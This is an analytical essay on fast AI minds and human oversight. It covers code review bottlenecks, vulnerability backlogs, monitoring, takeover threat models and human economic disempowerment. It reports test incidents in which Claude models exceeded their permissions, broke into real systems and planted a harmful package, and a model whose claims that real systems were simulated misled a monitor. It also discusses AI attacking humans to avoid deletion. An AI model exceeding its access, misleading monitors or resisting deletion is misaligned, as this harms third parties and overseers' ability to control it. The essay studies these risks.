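In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let one project achieve complete world domination. Whether any project gets one depends largely on how long the transition from human-level to far superior AI takes, compared with how far apart the leading projects are. If the transition takes a week and the second project is six months behind, the first will finish before the second starts. If it takes ten years, several projects will go through it at the same time,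 and each will have time to copy or obstruct the others.

Past technological races give a rough idea of how far ahead a leader might be. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite followed the Soviet one by less than four months. A transition lasting a few months could therefore end before or after a rival catches up. The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage, and the United States didn't disarm its rivals by force during its four years as the only nuclear power.

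The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing an AI method from building useful products and from changing how organisations work. The later stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people have to learn from experience what works. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. If AI spreads in the same way, a company with the best model in the laboratory may have little extra power outside it, and rivals will have years to catch up.

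Their argument is strong for hospitals and factories. If a state's AI designed a better missile defence in a week, the state would still need years to build it, and other countries could watch the construction. The argument is weaker when a leader doesn't need anyone else to adopt its technology. Breaking into a rival's computers requires no factories, customers or regulatory approval, and speed helps an attacker if it can find and exploit a flaw before the defenders repair it. The leader would still have to turn access to computers into lasting control of territory, weapons or money, while its rivals could disconnect their most important systems or retaliate by slower means.

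## Can slower people direct and check faster minds?

A company or state that gains a lead with fast minds still has to know what those minds are doing. Their output grows with their speed and number, but the time available to check it grows only if the owner hires more people. Suppose one person can review everything that ten emulated programmers write at human speed. If the owner runs them at 50x, the same person can review only 2% of their output. The owner then has to accept that most of the work goes unreviewed, hire 49 more reviewers, find a faster way to check, or slow the programmers down.

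Directing faster minds is easier than checking them, because one instruction can guide any number of copies. But an emulation that runs at 50 times human speed and gets new instructions every Monday experiences about a year between them, so the instructions have to cover a lot that the employer hasn't thought of yet.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days, or about 48,600 lines a day. Sumner was the only engineer in charge.

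People read code much more slowly than that. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* analyses 2,500 reviews at Cisco and concludes that nobody should read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. The company that sold Cisco its review software did the analysis, but an independent study, Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate.

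| Lines read per hour | Hours to read one day's output | Reviewers needed, at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 243 | 30 |
| 400 | 122 | 15 |
| 500 | 97 | 12 |
| 1,000 (too fast to be useful) | 49 | 6 |

Even if Sumner had done nothing but read, at 400 lines an hour he could have read less than 7% of each day's output. The change he merged added just over a million lines, so the real reading load was higher.

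Full review would have been affordable, though. Reading 535,000 lines at 400 an hour takes about 1,340 hours, or $134,000 if a reviewer costs $100 an hour. The model's tokens cost about $165,000 at public prices, so the port with full review would have cost about $300,000. Sumner estimates that porting by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or about $600,000 at the same hourly rate. But a single reviewer would have needed 33 working weeks. To keep the 11-day schedule, Sumner would have had to find 15 people who knew the program well and could work on nothing else.

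Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun already had about 60,000 of them, containing more than a million checks, and they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The new version had to pass all of them on six platforms, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running. AI reviewers also read every line. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasons for it. In one case they caught code that looked plausible and compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

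He spent most of his own time on the rules. He worked with Claude for about three hours on how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. When copies began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, rather than repairing the functions himself. The problem stopped within a few hours. He also read a lot of the new code side by side with the old.

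Nineteen known faults still got through, though the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the new language removed a safety check from the finished product, as designed, along with a necessary step. The test versions kept the step and worked correctly. Human readers might well have missed the fault too, since Kemerer and Paulk found that careful reviewers catch only a little over half of the defects in code. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

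Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so he has an interest in the project looking good. A translation is also about the easiest kind of large job to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A company that asks fast minds for a product nobody has built would first have to write the tests, and would discover the gaps in them only later.

### Where unchecked work piles up

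STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years and lists 1,665 for 2027. Its committee has 99 members, so the load has risen from about 8 papers per member to 17. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the increase to AI tools that let people solve important open problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, also rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

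Under the STOC 2027 instructions, nobody may put their name to more than five papers. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, which makes careless work embarrassing and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains it. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

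The video requirement makes authors do something at human speed for every paper, however quickly a model wrote it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, because watching them all would take nearly 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member. The conference may lose some good papers by people who explain badly. The committee calls all these rules experiments.

Software maintainers can't turn work away as easily, because a flaw in their code stays dangerous even if they don't have time to read the report. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models to look for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports 37,966 findings by November 2. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.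 VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings since early September and only 15 new fixes.

The ledger probably overstates the backlog. A dashboard that Anthropic updated on the same day lists 629 flaws as patched, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to the company. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which accepts only part of VulnCheck's criticism, points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even so, 629 fixes are few compared with nearly 38,000 findings.

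Anthropic had people check findings before passing them on, but they couldn't keep up. By October they had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. The company then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Results from one project can't disprove that figure, especially since curl's code may be unusually clean, but Stenberg now spends his own time checking Anthropic's findings.

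Companies with large staffs have done better. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to Anthropic. This suggests that money and staff limit fixing at least as much as the speed of human thought does. Where nobody can add money or staff, finding flaws faster helps only if someone can tell which to fix first, much as extra untested ideas help scientists only if they can tell which to test first.

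### What each kind of check costs

Sampling takes the least work. Suppose Sumner had read 32 of each day's 486 blocks of 100 lines, chosen at random, and noticed half of the faults in them. If 5% of all the blocks were faulty, he would have had a 56% chance of finding at least one faulty block that day. If only one block were faulty, his chance of finding it would have been about 3%. A sample can show that work is generally poor, but it will usually miss a single disastrous mistake.

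People who can check only a small part of the work they receive can also raise the penalty for the faults they find. Maruccia (2026) reports that arXiv, the main online archive for new research papers, now bans authors for a year if they submit AI-generated material they clearly haven't checked, such as text that still contains a chatbot's remarks to its user. Moderators can spot such a remark in a few minutes. The ban deters carelessness, but an author who deletes the remark can still submit a wrong proof.

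**Tests and formal proofs** take a lot of effort to set up but very little to repeat. They also keep up with a faster mind, since they run on computers too. A computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof, for example. People still had to make sure that the formal statement described the problem they cared about, but a statement is far shorter than its proof. This method doesn't cover a lot of work, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes a legal strategy wise or a paper worth hearing about.

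**AI reviewers** can read as fast as AI writers write, but they use more tokens. While fixing some 16,000 compiler errors, Bun's copies worked in groups of four, in which one wrote a correction, two reviewed it and one applied the result. The main weakness is that reviewers may share the writer's blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when the reviewers are copies that miss the same faults. A person can estimate the miss rate by planting known faults in some of the work. This takes the same few hours however much the machines produce, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

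An owner of emulations could appoint a fast emulation as the reviewer, and a person would then have to supervise only the reviewer. Using a copy of the programmer as the reviewer would be cheapest, but the copy would have the same blind spots and perhaps the same interests.

People can save their attention for **approving irreversible steps**. Sumner could merge the new Bun before he fully trusted it, because merging didn't release it to ordinary users. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's security product lets a model suggest a repair, but a person must approve it before it goes into use.

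Requiring human approval for irreversible steps stops working when there are too many of them. Suppose an agent takes 600 steps an hour, one in a hundred needs approval, and a careful approval takes five minutes. One person can supervise two agents. If the agents become ten times faster, each one needs five people, or it spends most of its time waiting. People will be under pressure to approve steps without reading them, or to classify fewer steps as irreversible.

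**Slower operation** sacrifices whatever the lost time was worth, which can be nothing if the next stage of work is already at capacity. Some software maintainers asked Anthropic to send vulnerability reports more slowly because they needed time to write the fixes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average. In other work, a brief automatic halt like those in financial markets loses less time than running slowly all the time, but something has to detect the trouble first.

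An owner who weighs these costs will tend to check too little when other people bear the damage. An hour of checking that costs $100 and prevents $500 of expected harm is worth doing, but if only $50 of that harm would fall on the owner, the owner saves money by skipping it. Making owners legally liable for the other $450 would give them a financial reason to check, if someone could trace the harm to them.

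### Harm before anyone can step in

The number of steps a mind takes before anyone stops it is its speed multiplied by the time people take to react. If people need 15 minutes to notice a problem and respond, an emulation running at 50 times human speed has had 12.5 subjective hours to make it worse, and one running at 1,000 times has had more than six working weeks.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were asked to find a piece of information on a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

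The number of runs seems to have been a bigger problem than thinking speed. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for anyone watching to intervene. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by having AI agents search about 141,000 records. That search missed some records, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, with far less effort than having a person watch every run.

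Isolation would not have been enough in a separate case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic has since tested its newer automatic monitors on the old records. The monitors that can block a model's actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic already knew about the incidents used in these tests, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch something new.

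### What complete records add

A perfect memory can help the people in charge as well as the machine. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At five minutes per record, that review would have taken a person about 380 working years.

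The researchers could also go back to a moment in the records, change the evidence the model saw and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on with its attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An owner could rerun a saved emulation's bad decision in the same way to see what would have prevented it, which no employer can do with a human employee. But if the emulation has experiences, each rerun would put it through the event again.

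Complete records can still mislead. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the simulation, based on what the models had written. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what they wrote, and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It has given METR, an independent testing organisation, broad access to the records and to its staff.

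### Targeting in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has raised the question of whether people can check machine-assisted decisions quickly enough when lives depend on them. Palantir's AI system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November Newsweek article. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

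Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

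A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people working in parallel could have spent much longer on each. Twenty people working around the clock would have had 29 minutes per target, and two hundred would have had nearly five hours. Planners could also have checked many targets before the war began. We can't say whether speed contributed to the deaths without knowing how many people reviewed the Minab target, for how long and with what information.

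More time would not necessarily have helped. If the file on the building was out of date, an officer could have studied it for hours and still approved the strike, unless they looked for a newer picture or listened to one of the warnings. Knowing that a person made the final decision also tells us little about how well they could check it. Maven's records, if complete, might show what the software recommended and what the officer saw before approving the strike.

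## Would people share in the wealth or lose their hold on it?

If digital minds pushed wages down to a few cents an hour, people would have to live on what they own or on what others give them. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a 2012 talk, Hanson predicts that anyone with shares or real estate could live comfortably in an economy full of brain emulations, because those assets would gain value as the economy grew. People would start in a strong position, since at first they would own everything.

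The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson argues that an economy of emulations might double every month, because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

### Savings through five doublings

Suppose the economy doubles every month. Anna, Ben and Carla each start with $10,000, earn no wages and spend $2,000 in the first month. Anna keeps her money in shares that double with the economy, and her living costs stay the same. Ben keeps his in the same shares, but his rent and food double in price every month. Carla's living costs stay the same, but she keeps her money in an account that pays no interest.

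| Months | Anna (shares, steady costs) | Ben (shares, rising costs) | Carla (cash, steady costs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $34,000 | $32,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $66,000 | $56,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $130,000 | $96,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $258,000 | $160,000 | $0 |

After five months Anna is rich and Carla has nothing left. Ben looks well off, but his next month will cost $64,000, and his money will run out after ten months. His problem could be common if data centres bid up the price of land and energy.

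At this rate of growth, Anna would need only a little over $2,000 in shares to spend $2,000 a month and still get richer. At today's rate, she would need about $520,000. Hanson's forecast of a comfortable life therefore depends heavily on his forecast of growth, which Caplan called the book's "single craziest claim". Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, and would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. If they did double it, Anna would need about $260,000. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that similar obstacles probably delayed the earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, but didn't prevent them.

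Anna's savings grow 26-fold while the economy grows 32-fold, so even she ends up with a smaller share of the world's wealth. Hanson likewise expects people's total wealth to rise fast while their share falls. He advises owning a variety of assets and not depending on wages.

### Would fast minds respect old property?

Hanson compares people in this economy to today's retirees. Workers don't rob retired people, partly because many of them have retired parents and friends, and partly because seizing pensions would threaten everyone's savings. Emulations would have similar reasons for restraint. Hanson expects their minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, after which they could retire cheaply by running at a thousandth of their working speed. A retired emulation might then be as slow as a person and, like a person, would depend on courts and banks staffed by faster minds.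 Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Fuller on Age of Em* describes people and emulations sharing financial, legal and political institutions. The comparison fits AI systems less well, because they may have no retirement to protect.

Caplan objected in his Econlib review that speed would multiply even a small risk of emulations seizing people's property. If each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of doing so, and about a hundred generations passed in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure would be about 40% a year. That figure depends heavily on how fast emulations run. With generations of 25 subjective years, it would be about 18% at 1,000 times human speed and 1% at 50 times.

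Bostrom and Shulman have a similar worry about wars, revolutions and expropriations. If a digital society ran at 1,000 times human speed and had one such upheaval per subjective century, a human could expect 800 of them in an 80-year life. They conclude that humans would need a far more stable peace than history has provided.

Both calculations assume that danger builds up with subjective time. If upheavals mostly follow economic change, speed may matter less. Hanson points out that an economy that doubles every week might seem to a very fast mind to double only once in a thousand years, so that mind would live in a very stable world. But he calls a peaceful retirement for people only "a reasonable hope" and says he can predict little beyond the emulation era, which he expects to last only a year or two. In an October 2016 comment on Econlib, he put the chance that emulations would exterminate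 mankind within a year of their creation at 30% at most.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any attack, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. People also have leverage because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

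Competition would weaken these ties. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that did so might fall behind other states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or other resources and need their citizens' cooperation less. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A protest that stops a tenth of those wage tax payments costs it $7 billion. If AI companies paid $95 billion and people paid $5 billion, a protest that stopped a tenth of people's payments would cost it only $500 million.

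Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but have little say in how the economy develops, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich. A government could prevent absolute disempowerment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but this would make people more dependent on the government while reducing its need for them.

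Resource wealth doesn't always undermine democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, army and oil industry, and nobody knows how a state would behave if it needed hardly anyone.

Both sides of this debate cite the decline of the aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues mention Millidge's argument that England's landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite the capital they started with. In a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett uses the aristocracy's decline to argue that groups often lose relative power as an economy grows, and that people don't generally consider this bad. Many English aristocrats did stay comfortable, but the new economy kept producing food and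 homes because the people who overtook them also needed both, and digital minds don't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would notice their disempowerment and organise against it, perhaps long before machines could replace them. The expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval by itself, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

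Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Resistance would probably work best early, while strikes still cost employers money. Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats this loss of power as the default even if developers learn to make AI do what they want, and he thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

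### Minds with other aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a much faster end. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) notes that developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, and that many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superhuman AI to have aims that nobody chose, and they think keeping people alive would almost never be the best way to achieve them. The AI would put the land and energy that people rely on to other uses, even if it didn't hate anyone.

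Hanson's retirees are safe because anyone who might rob them relies on the same courts. An AI that could run its own mines, factories and power stations would lose nothing if the courts collapsed. Speed makes the threat worse because people would have less time to respond. Yudkowsky asked readers of his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* to picture an alien civilisation "thinking at millions of times human speeds".

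The argument holds only if an AI is both hostile to human interests and able to manage without people. Until robots can maintain power stations and chip factories, an AI that wrecked the human economy would also cut off its own supply of electricity and chips. Fast thinking speeds up planning those robots more than building them. A rival AI might also stop such an attack, unless the attacker had the kind of decisive lead discussed earlier.

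A superhuman AI could also leave people alone while giving up almost nothing, since less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky has answered that billionaires don't give money to strangers just because the sum is tiny to them, which is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to be generous automatically. But an AI with even a slight concern for people might spare the Earth when it would lose so little, so the disagreement is partly about whether training would leave it with any such concern.

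In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that people will stay in charge as long as AIs are psychologically like robots, but that humanlike emulations would probably do terrible things to the first generation of people who met them. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead that AI minds will be too unlike ours.

### Trade between fast and slow minds

Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas an AI could tell us both. This is a reply to people who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us, who often cite ants as a comparison. Grace argues that ants could do a lot of work we would pay for. A million of them eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour.

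Grace accepts that the comparison is less comforting in one respect, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. Even then, people could sometimes earn something by getting out of the way, just as we would gladly pay ants in honey to leave the house.

People would probably find it easier to earn money from property than from work. Employing a slow person can take up more of a fast mind's time than it saves, as in the care-plan example, and the delay recurs with every task. Renting land takes only one agreement. For an emulation running at 1,000x, waiting a day for a landowner's signature would feel like nearly three years, but a 20-year lease would then give it 20,000 subjective years on the site. This kind of trade could continue long after human work had lost its value, but only if taking the land would cost more than renting it.

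The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a different comparison in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. He shows people a slow-motion film of passengers hardly moving on a railway platform, then asks the viewers to imagine machines acting for a year at 10 million times human speed. To such machines, people would seem like plants or rocks. Critch has tried the argument on about 30 people, and those who saw the film spent considerably longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. The film seems to persuade people, but that doesn't show the danger is real.

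Several commenters objected that machines can't act as fast as they think. The energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew 100 times as fast would need at least 10,000 times the energy. Another commenter calculated that the film slows time by a factor of only about 26, which suggests that people would look almost motionless even to a moderately fast mind. But being slow doesn't by itself determine how others treat us. People clear some forests but protect other, equally slow-growing ones because somebody owns or values them.

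### Property rights as a basis for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law gives people and advanced AI systems reason to attack each other. An AI has no legal protection against deletion, and people can't be sure what it will do to avoid being deleted. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1, while a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then does one point better by attacking, whatever the other side does.

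Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefited both. If those deals raised the value of peace for each side from 3 to 5, peace would be worth more than a surprise attack, which would be worth 4. Attacking would remain the best response to an attack, so each side would still have to trust the other to keep the peace. They argue from human safety, not AI welfare, and compare the effect of these deals to the way trade discourages war between countries.

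In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems with property would come to rely on the property system, so they would not want to undermine it by robbing people. They might also worry that newer models could rob them in turn.

Trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. A property system can also leave some people out. European settlers in North America and Australia respected each other's property while taking land from the people already living there. AI systems could do the same to humans if they could reliably tell whether the victim of a theft was a human or another AI.

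Speed could also make peace less attractive. Suppose an emulation can earn $1 billion a year by trading with people or take $15 billion once by force. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, the trade is worth $20 billion to it now, which is more than it would gain by force. If it runs at 50 times human speed and discounts at 5% per subjective year, the same trade is worth only $400 million. Speed would not have this effect on an AI agent working for a patient owner, or on an emulation that cared about the distant future.

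Kulveit and colleagues take the opposite approach to Salib and Goldstein. They suggest, among other measures, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, because every asset an AI owns gives it more influence. Giving AI systems rights might therefore reduce the risk of a sudden war but speed up a gradual loss of control.

### Elections and courts on human time

Fast minds could change a great deal between one human decision and the next. The table assumes minds running at 50 times human speed and an economy that doubles every month, as Hanson expects for emulations.

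| Human process | Subjective time that passes | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Three months of public comment on a new rule | 12.5 years | 8 times |
| A lawsuit that takes a year | 50 years | about 4,000 times |
| Two years between elections to the US House | 100 years | about 17 million times |

If the economy doubled every year instead, it would grow only fourfold between elections. A single legislature would still have a lot to manage, but it could revise the law before the law became irrelevant.

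A slow legal system can also protect people. If a government must wait for a vote before it can seize property, a sudden change of mind does less harm. Slowness becomes a problem when fast minds can act without waiting but people must follow the full procedure to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger in culture, because people usually need years to learn to recognise a new kind of manipulation and AI systems could invent new kinds much faster.

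People could have fast minds act on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent a person's interests at machine speed. Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement after both sides had inspected them. People could then take years to agree on a law and leave its enforcement to an AI fast enough to keep up with other digital minds. But a treaty bot would enforce a bad agreement just as reliably, and Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early.

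### Who would gain?

Developers would gain most while nobody could match their models, and customers and chip owners would gain most after that.

Companies that use digital minds may not benefit for long if their rivals can rent the same ones. An accountancy firm might cut its costs by 90% and then have to cut its fees by nearly as much. A firm that also owns something scarce, such as a port or farmland, could keep more of the gain.

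Savers would need to own assets that grow with the economy, and those could be hard to identify. A fund of today's listed companies would miss most of the growth if it happened in private companies or ones not yet founded. A retired teacher with a fixed pension could end up in Carla's position.

People without savings would be most at risk. Caplan summarised Hanson's forecast as plenty for people and subsistence for robots. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replies that the real division would be plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. People without savings would probably fare worst in a country with no AI companies. Their government might want to support them but would have little to tax, and they couldn't vote in the countries that had those companies.

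### Taxing the gains or spreading ownership

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue to fund redistribution and subsidise human work in important fields. They describe measures that limit AI's influence as stopgaps, because the more such measures cost, the harder companies will try to avoid them. Countries that don't adopt them might also become the richest and most powerful.

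Very fast growth would also make annual taxes small relative to a company's profits by the time the company paid them. Suppose a company's profit doubles every month and reaches $1 million in December. Its profit for the year is about $2 million, so a 50% tax comes to about $1 million. If the company pays nine months later, it will by then be making $512 million a month, and the tax will take 0.2% of one month's profit. A government could collect the tax monthly or take shares in the company, which would gain value as profits grew.

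Alaska already invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The cut illustrates the weakness Kulveit and colleagues see in redistribution, which is that the state controls the money. Alaskans could still vote against the politicians responsible, however.

Giving people shares of their own would make them less dependent on yearly budgets. But poor people might have to sell early. If Carla received $10,000 in shares and sold them in the first month to pay her rent, the buyer would have $320,000 five months later. Letting people spend the dividends but not sell the shares would prevent this, though it would also stop them from using the shares in an emergency.

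### Minds with claims of their own

Digital minds might deserve part of the wealth if their interests matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles of fairness could then leave people with very little. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, giving it to the digital minds would provide 120 times as much life. Speed could strengthen their claims, since a faster mind gets more subjective life from each calendar year.

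Treating digital minds and people equally is expensive when the minds can be copied. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $1 trillion a year on a basic income of $20,000 each. If 950 million digital minds had the same right to it, the same budget would give everyone $1,000. A digital mind on cheap hardware might be able to live on that, but a person couldn't. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair, since societies would limit human births too if people could have a baby every few minutes. Anyone who made a copy might have to set aside enough money to support it and share their vote with it.

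"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and people get 0.01%. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would get nearly everything they wanted. People could be very rich too, because after the economy had doubled 14 times, 0.01% of its output would be more than the whole world produces today.

The same split would be terrible for people if it applied to land. Eight billion people would share 0.01% of the Earth's land, about 15,000 square kilometres, or half the size of Belgium. The compromise therefore works only if people keep much more than 0.01% of the Earth and digital minds get most of their resources elsewhere. Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources to come from space. They also suggest, with decreasing confidence, that everyone should have access to a fantastically good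 life, that each person should get at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and that humanity should control a significant part of all resources, perhaps 10%.

People would still need some way to keep their share of the wealth once digital minds outnumbered them. One option is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold people's share. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to societies that willingly support the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They are less sure that it would be right to design minds to agree to such an arrangement.

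### Where the views part

| | Hanson | Kulveit and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the minds like? | Much like the people they copy | Possibly obedient | Their aims conflict with human survival |
| Do they need courts and markets? | Yes | Yes, but these may stop serving people | No |
| Would property protect people? | Probably, for a while | Only while states enforce it | No |
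| What should people do now? | Own varied assets and share institutions with emulations | Keep human influence over institutions | Stop anyone from building superhuman AI |

Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right at different times. Early digital minds would need human technicians and suppliers, so they would have good reason to respect human property. Later minds might not need either, and Hanson's argument would then hold only if the habit of respecting property outlasted the reason for it, or if the minds needed the same rules to deal with each other.

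Hanson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether owners can keep their property after losing their other sources of power. In 1972 Idi Amin's government expelled most of Uganda's Asian minority, who owned a large part of the country's businesses, and gave them 90 days to leave. The economy suffered badly, as Hanson's argument would predict, but the prospect of that damage didn't stop the government. Retirees are much safer than Uganda's Asians were, partly because they vote in large numbers and have children working throughout the government and police. People living on capital among digital minds might have the wealth of retirees without those protections.
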